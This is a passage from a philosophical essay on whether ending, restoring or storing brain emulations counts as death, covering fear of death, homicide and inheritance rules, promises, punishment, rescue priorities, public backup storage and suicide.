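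Selection could still affect how bad it is to end an emulation, because it can change desires as well as beliefs. An emulation who believes she will survive in another copy could be mistaken, but it is less clear what she could be mistaken about if she has no wish to continue after this afternoon's work. If death is bad for people partly because it frustrates their desires, ending her does less harm than ending someone who is desperate to live. On the deprivation account, her lack of desire doesn't reduce the harm, because she might have had 40 good years whether or not she wanted them.

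An emulated worker's contentment can excuse only so much. Bostrom and Shulman argue that even informed consent doesn't reliably protect a digital mind if somebody has engineered the consent, or if one unusually compliant person has copied herself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also think people should try not to make minds that will probably lead unhappy lives, even if those minds would be glad to have been made. If an employer tried a thousand variations of a worker until one of them smiled at the thought of deletion, he still wouldn't know whether deletion was harmless.

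### Does denying the self reduce fear?

Parfit thought that giving up belief in a lasting self should make death less frightening, and Buddhist philosophers have made similar claims for much longer. If they are right, an emulation could lose her fear through argument, without any selection. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* notes that even if such an attitude is rational, it may not console anyone, and that only evidence can settle whether it does.

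Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, looked for that evidence among Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus near Varanasi and Americans, most of them Christian or nonreligious. They first asked 520 participants how connected they would be to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Participants also rated their belief in an unchanging core self from 1 to 7. A largely similar group said whether they coped with the prospect of death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same over time.

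The researchers then gave 1,585 people a questionnaire about why dying in a year's time would frighten them. Four of its 31 items concerned self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". In a final task, 1,181 people imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them another six. They could give the dose to a stranger instead, and the researchers varied how much time it would add to the stranger's life.

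| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Copes by denying a lasting self | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Keeps the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
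| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than anyone else, and all of them rated their connection to their self five years ahead as zero. Yet they were by far the most afraid of self-annihilation, and nearly three-quarters would have kept the medicine even if it gave the stranger more than five years. When the researchers asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer, the scholars gave an average of only 2.23 for fear of self-annihilation.

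According to the paper's abstract, the monastics feared death more than any other group, but this is true only of their fear of self-annihilation. Their overall score on the fear questionnaire was about the same as most other groups'. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of such belief doesn't explain the result.

Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still had the feeling of self that their doctrine was supposed to remove. People who remember their first kiss feel that it happened to them, whatever they believe about the self. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate belief that only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. The monastics may even have been worse off than the others if their training had weakened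 their belief in a self that passes from one life to the next but not their sense of being one person within this life.

*Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhist practice, describes a culture in which people fear death because they understand it intimately, and use that fear to loosen their attachments. A high score on the questionnaire might therefore come from taking death seriously rather than from a failure of the teaching. This explains the medicine task less well, but Nichols and colleagues mention that the monastics may have thought they could do more good with the extra months than a random stranger could.

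The study compared existing groups, which differ in much besides their beliefs about the self, so it cannot show that denying the self causes fear. But its results make it unlikely that accepting a doctrine is enough to remove fear. An emulation could sincerely hold the last-copy view, recite it whenever she felt anxious and still be terrified at 6 p.m. Lenders who wanted calm workers would learn more by watching how copies behaved near the end than by asking their views on personal identity.

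Unlike the monastics, an emulation would have the experience of being restored. Suppose Mara has 100 accidents over several centuries. Each time, she wakes remembering the evening before and hears that she has lost a day. After the hundredth, she might be no more afraid of accidents than of falling asleep. Repeated experience may well reduce the fear where doctrine failed to, but it would be poor evidence that she had survived. None of her memories come from the last hours of a copy that ended, because no backup recorded those hours. She would remember 100 harmless restorations even if the one-copy view were true and 100 people had died.

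## Rules for killing, restoring and storing

Courts have to decide who killed a victim even while philosophers disagree about death, and they can adopt a working definition without a theory of what a person is. In *People v. Eulo* (1984), New York's highest court had to decide whether a defendant escaped liability for homicide because surgeons had removed the victim's organs while machines kept the heart beating. If the victim was still alive at that point, the surgeons might have caused the death. According to The Legal Geeks' *Is it really murder if the victim lives on in a digital form* (2018), the court held that the defendant could still be liable, because when only machines keep up a person's heartbeat and breathing, the person is dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working.

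For a human being, one date of death serves most legal purposes, including homicide charges, inheritance and creditors' claims against the estate. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* lists survival, advance directives, moral responsibility and compensation as distinct practical concerns. For an emulation, these may need different answers. Homicide law mainly protects the victim, while contract law also protects the other party, who loses just as much from a broken promise whether or not a restored person remembers making it.

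Taken literally, the three views of survival lead to the following rules for someone with a usable backup.

| Question | One-copy view | Last-copy view | Degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is destroying the running copy homicide? | Yes | No | More nearly so, the older the backup |
| Do her heirs inherit? | Yes | No | Only if the backup is very old |
| Does the restored person owe what she promised after the backup? | No | Yes | Less, the older the backup |
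| Is she guilty of crimes committed after the backup? | No | Yes | Less, the older the backup |
| Should rescuers save people without backups first? | No | Yes | Usually |
| What kind of wrong is deleting her unused backup? | Something like damage to property | Endangering her life | Endangering whatever the backup would have saved |
| Is it suicide to end herself and expect to be restored? | Yes | No | Partly |

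### Killing someone who has a backup

Suppose a man deliberately destroys Mara's computer at 6 p.m., and the firm restores her from the midnight backup. On the last-copy view he has killed nobody, so a court would need a lesser charge. Aaronson would call deleting the last copy murder because nobody could replace it, but compares deleting any other copy to property damage. Exolymph (2016) quotes a writer who thinks that deleting five of ten copies of a program seems "at most like assault". Exolymph replies that ten copies of a person would be ten conscious minds, and that killing five wouldn't be acceptable just because they were identical.

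*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* asks whether it matters if the victim's backup is ten days or ten years old. A court that accepted the degree view could treat the attack as an injury and punish it according to what the victim lost. Anyone who wiped out ten years of a human being's memories would presumably face a severe sentence. But the age of the backup is a poor guide to the attacker's guilt. If he didn't know about the backup, he was trying to end Mara permanently. If he relied on a backup that turned out to be corrupt, he risked her life.

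The last-copy view also makes it hard to identify the killer when two people act separately. Suppose Mara has no other running copies. Someone deletes both her backups on Monday, and someone else, unaware of this, destroys her computer on Tuesday. Neither act alone would have killed her. A court could convict whoever happened to act last, or hold both responsible for a death that perhaps neither intended.

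I think the safest rule is to forbid anyone to end a running copy without her consent, even if she has backups, and to base the punishment on how much is permanently lost. A court could apply this rule without deciding whether the restored Mara is the victim. The rule would mainly inconvenience employers who use short-lived copies, since they would have to offer retirement to any copy who refused to be ended.

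### The versions a developer discards

A developer could end far more emulations than any murderer could. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation, Emma, in 2080. The company starts from averages of thousands of volunteers' brain scans and adjusts them by trial and error, so Emma doesn't continue any one person. It tests whether she would act against humanity, erases her memories, returns her to earlier and more productive states, and deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad allow that a person might survive some kinds of memory erasure, but they argue that deleting a copy and leaving no remnant of her seriously wrongs her, unless the company has an excuse such as self-defence.

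They don't think OpenMind can claim self-defence. The early versions of Emma were too confused to threaten anybody. The later ones posed no immediate threat, and destroying them was like assassinating innocent scientists because someone might misuse their abilities. OpenMind also created the danger. Its best defence may be that it had treated Emma so badly that ending her was the lesser misfortune, but that would concede the other charges against it.

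Bradley and Saad argue that saving backups of Emma at important stages would at best reduce wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation, since they think the company already wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes and foreseeing the harm. They also ask when the company should save her and what would stop someone from destroying the backups later. Their point about creation seems too strong for a backup that nobody runs, because it has no experiences. But if nobody ever runs it, the company has only stored Emma indefinitely instead of erasing her.

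How many Emmas the company has wrongfully destroyed depends on the definition of death. On the last-copy view, deleting one of two nearly identical Emmas destroys nobody. But the company keeps changing her values, so some versions may be quite unlike any that survive. Losing those could count as a death even on that view.

### Who controls the hardware

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, warned that an emulation's survival depends on hardware that she may not control. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares her position to a small child's, except that she has an adult's abilities and the dependence may last all her life. He starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which B is vulnerable to A if three conditions hold:

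1. B lacks something she needs in order to flourish.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree. Mara would be less vulnerable if several independent firms could run her, or if the law limited the firm's freedom to switch her off. A backup held by another organisation would also help, but on the one-copy view it would have to contain her latest state.

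Chomanski tests whether creating such a vulnerable person is wrong by imagining a device that can alter someone's personality or kill them at the press of a button. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will implant the device and give a man called Balthasar sole control of it. Chomanski thinks accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world can be relied on to act justly, but wrong if nearly everyone there is selfish and cruel. He concludes that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics, and he favours several competing institutions over a central monopoly.

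Even good rules would be hard to enforce inside a private computer, because an owner could imprison or murder a digital mind without anybody outside noticing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child protection services. To protect privacy, the inspector could itself be a digital mind that reports any crime and then discards its memories of the inspection. If discarding them meant restoring the inspector from a backup made before the inspection, every inspection would end in a death on the one-copy view.

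### Deleting a backup nobody needs

Schwitzgebel imagines that a Dr. Evil deletes Shriya's backup. She never needs it or learns that it is gone. Schwitzgebel is sure that the deletion wrongs her by putting her at risk, but asks whether it is more like assault or reckless endangerment.

Deleting Shriya's backup seems closer to endangerment than to assault, since assault in the common law usually involves making the victim expect violence, and Shriya expects nothing. Her ignorance makes the deletion worse in one respect, because she may go parachuting believing she has a backup. Dr. Evil also acts deliberately, so on the last-copy view, if he plans to destroy her body the next day, deleting the backup is part of an attempted murder.

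How serious an offence it is to delete a backup should depend on which copies are left. With a 1% yearly risk to each copy, deleting one of Mara's two backups makes a total loss 100 times more likely, and deleting both makes it 10,000 times more likely. On the degree view, the age of the remaining backups also matters. If Dr. Evil deletes last night's backup but leaves one from the night before, he has put only one more day at risk.

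On the one-copy view, the backup could never have saved Mara's life, so deleting it doesn't endanger her. Like burning an author's unpublished book, deleting it may still wrong her, because she wanted someone to carry on her work and look after her family.

### Estates and promises

In Schwitzgebel's case, the restored Shriya keeps her possessions, and nobody else inherits. A legal system based on the one-copy view could produce the same result if people named their restored successors as heirs in their wills. Without such a will, the restored person might find that her relatives owned her home.

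Stored backups are a harder case. According to Live Science, Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property, and whether inactive backups should get a share too. Suppose a stored emulation keeps $1 million, invested at 1% a year. After 1,000 years she would own about $21 billion, and her heirs would have received nothing. Many countries let a court presume a missing person dead after some years. A court could similarly release a stored emulation's property without allowing anyone to erase her, so she would count as dead for inheritance but not for homicide.

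When both copies are running, they could divide the property. Max More wrote in 1991 that full duplicates should have all the original's rights once they had settled the division. Orion's Arm, an online science-fiction encyclopedia, describes copies forming something like a corporation, with shared ownership and a legal way to split up. In another of its arrangements, which makes the last-copy view law, only the group has rights, so illegally erasing one member counts only as vandalism.

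It is also unclear whether a restored person must keep promises made during the lost months. Shriya agreed in July to give lectures in China, and the restored Shriya, whose memories stop in March, dreads the idea. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go, but might not have to if the backup were five years old, and presumably wouldn't if it were from childhood. This fits the degree view, but it ignores the organisers, who may have sold tickets and would lose the same amount if she cancelled, however old the backup was.

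The law could treat the promise as a debt on the first Shriya's estate. If the second Shriya takes over that property, she should refund the organisers from it, but nobody should force her to give the lectures. Sandberg also asks whether a contract binds both copies when one party splits. The organisers could reasonably claim the lectures once, from either copy, because they paid for only one set.

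An emulation's most important contract may be with the company that hosts her. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss the television series *Upload*, in which people give up their legal personhood by accepting a company's terms of service before uploading. They think current California law would uphold such terms. A customer who objected to a standard contract would have to show that its terms were overly harsh or one-sided, not just that the parties had unequal bargaining power. In the series, courts don't seem to regard uploads as legal persons, so an upload could not make that complaint in court. Hosting firms should therefore not be free to define death in their contracts.

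Some agreements work only if a copy is erased. In one of Hanson's examples, someone makes you a proposal, but you aren't allowed to see his confidential information. A short-lived copy of you reads it, reports only whether you should accept, and is then erased. On the one-copy view, a court that enforced this agreement would be ordering a killing. Storing the copy in encrypted form would keep the secret nearly as well.

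### A crime in the lost months

The restored Shriya can argue that she is no guiltier of a crime committed in July than a duplicate running since March would be. But she also takes over the first Shriya's home and bank account, and it would be odd if she could keep stolen money because she didn't remember stealing it. She could be required to return it without being found guilty. Schwitzgebel also asks whether she should accept a Nobel Prize for work done after the backup. If she may, it is harder to explain why she shouldn't also be blamed for the crime.

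One of his readers feels strongly that restored people must face punishment for crimes committed after the backup, as a deterrent. If they were never liable, someone who doesn't mind being restored could commit a crime, destroy herself and come back innocent. Mara could steal a fortune at 5 p.m., hide it where her restored self would think to look, and destroy her computer at 6.

This trick appeals only to people who care about their restored successors. Someone who holds the one-copy view would see it as killing herself to avoid prison. If she held the last-copy view, she would expect to lose only the 18 hours since midnight, but she would also dread a prison sentence for the restored Mara. Punishing the restored person therefore deters the people most likely to try the trick.

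The restored person may still not deserve prison. If the one-copy view is true, the court would be punishing an innocent woman to deter others. It could limit the injustice by asking when the original Mara made the plan. If she made it before midnight, the restored Mara remembers it and shares the guilty intention. If she thought of it in the afternoon and then died in what the court is sure was an accident, there is less need to punish her successor, because nobody used the restoration to escape.

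Sentencing is more complicated when a criminal has several copies. The same reader suggests dividing the punishment among them if the criminal divides her concern in the same way. The total expected punishment then has to exceed the expected benefit of the crime. This works if the copies also share the proceeds. But suppose a thief spends the money herself and then becomes ten copies, each of whom matters to her a tenth as much as she does. A ten-year sentence divided equally among them would deter her no more than one year in prison would have before the split. To deter her as much as ten years would have, the court would have to imprison every copy for ten years, or 100 years in total.

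If someone committed a crime and was then copied, the copies would all remember it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies may share responsibility, just as we hold a person responsible for what they did years ago. Walker argues in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2019) that theories of identity that don't allow a person to branch have particular trouble with criminal punishment. For example, if splitting ended the original person, a murderer could copy himself and both copies could claim to be somebody new.

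Bostrom and Shulman add that personal punishment won't deter groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves. Sanctions might instead have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members.

### Whom to rescue first

Schwitzgebel imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago. He thinks the firefighters should probably save the humans. None of the three views gives a reason to disagree when the numbers are equal, because two people die either way on the one-copy view, and the humans have more to lose on the other two.

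The views conflict when the number of people at risk differs between the two sides. If the choice were between one human and three people with backups, the one-copy view would favour saving the three, while the last-copy view would favour saving the human. On the degree view, the answer depends on how old the backups are. Seven months is 1.7% of a 35-year life, so three such losses are small compared with a whole life. If the backups dated from childhood, the three losses could together outweigh the human's. The human would also lose all of her future, which these percentages leave out.

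Schwitzgebel also asks whether governments should subsidise healthcare more heavily for humans than for AI persons who cost as much to maintain. If people who can't be restored always come first, those with backups don't have fully equal rights, and they have a reason to hide their backups or not make any. It seems better to consider backups only in emergencies, when rescuers can't save everyone, and to ignore them when deciding who gets ordinary care.

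### Should the public pay for storage?

If someone can die for lack of a backup, there is a case for public storage. Schwitzgebel asks whether governments should subsidise backups for people who can't afford them. Storage has other uses too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that society can later compensate them for restrictions it imposed for safety. Early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, and Live Science reports Sandberg's view that we would have a duty to care for them. If their records survive, somebody might be able to repair them one day.

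The main objection is that this could involve too many people. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's concern that if we may not switch off such patients, they could accumulate and need significant resources. How much they would need depends on whether we must run them or only store them. At the prices used earlier for slow retirement, storing a billion emulations would cost about $10 a year, while running them all at human speed would cost $100 billion. The storage prices are very uncertain and leave out guarding the records and checking them for errors, but the gap is so large that a duty to store would still be far easier to meet than a duty to run.

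A duty to store might also be worth much less, since a person stored forever loses as much of her future as one who is erased. Gizmodo raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that she can take part in the society around her. Storage alone would not satisfy such a right.

Public storage has other dangers. A central archive would attract thieves, and a government that held everyone's backups could restart its critics in secret and question them. Anyone who could make copies cheaply could also leave the public to look after millions of them.

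I would support a limited duty to store backups, in which the public pays for a few backups of each person and whoever makes extra copies pays to store them. The public backups should be kept in separate institutions, under keys that no single institution controls. Under the last-copy view, one recent backup for each lineage would be enough. The degree view would require separate backups for copies who had become very different from each other, and the one-copy view would require saving the latest state of every copy who stops.

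### Ending oneself

Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide. Creating an emulation may also require something like suicide by the person being scanned. Sandberg told Live Science that scanning will most likely destroy the original brain, which makes it equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success".

Sandberg also considers it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if someone will restore her afterwards. On the last-copy view she risks very little, and on the degree view she loses the hours since her backup. On the one-copy view the experimenters are killing a volunteer, so the usual limits on research should apply. Her consent may not settle the matter. Bradley and Saad point out, in discussing Emma, that consent at one moment doesn't guarantee consent later, particularly when the process changes the person who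 gave it. If she asks the experimenters to stop, they could at least pause the copy and store her, but anyone who restarted her would first have to find a way to relieve her pain.

A right to suicide that covered only the running copy would protect Mara very little. If an owner mistreated her and she ended herself, he could restore her from her midnight backup and mistreat her again. She therefore needs some power to forbid others to run her backups.

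That power can't extend to other running copies. On the last-copy view, Mara isn't dead while Mara-2 is alive, so a right to ensure her own death would seem to include a right to kill Mara-2. Few people will accept that implication, and it is a good reason not to base a right to suicide on the last-copy view. Mara-2 also has a claim on any backup from before the split, since it records her early life as much as Mara's, so Mara shouldn't be able to delete it without Mara-2's agreement.

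If there are no other copies, we still have to decide whether Mara at 70 may delete a backup made when she was 30. The backup isn't conscious and can't object, but if someone ran it, the younger Mara would probably want to live. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states approve or veto later changes to a digital mind. But asking the younger Mara would mean running the backup, which would create someone with a life of her own to lose, whatever she answered.

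A waiting period would avoid that difficulty. The firm could stop Mara as soon as she made a settled request, forbid anyone to restart her, and delete the backups only after several years. But she can't change her mind while she is stopped, so the delay would protect her only if someone else had the authority to wake her and ask again.
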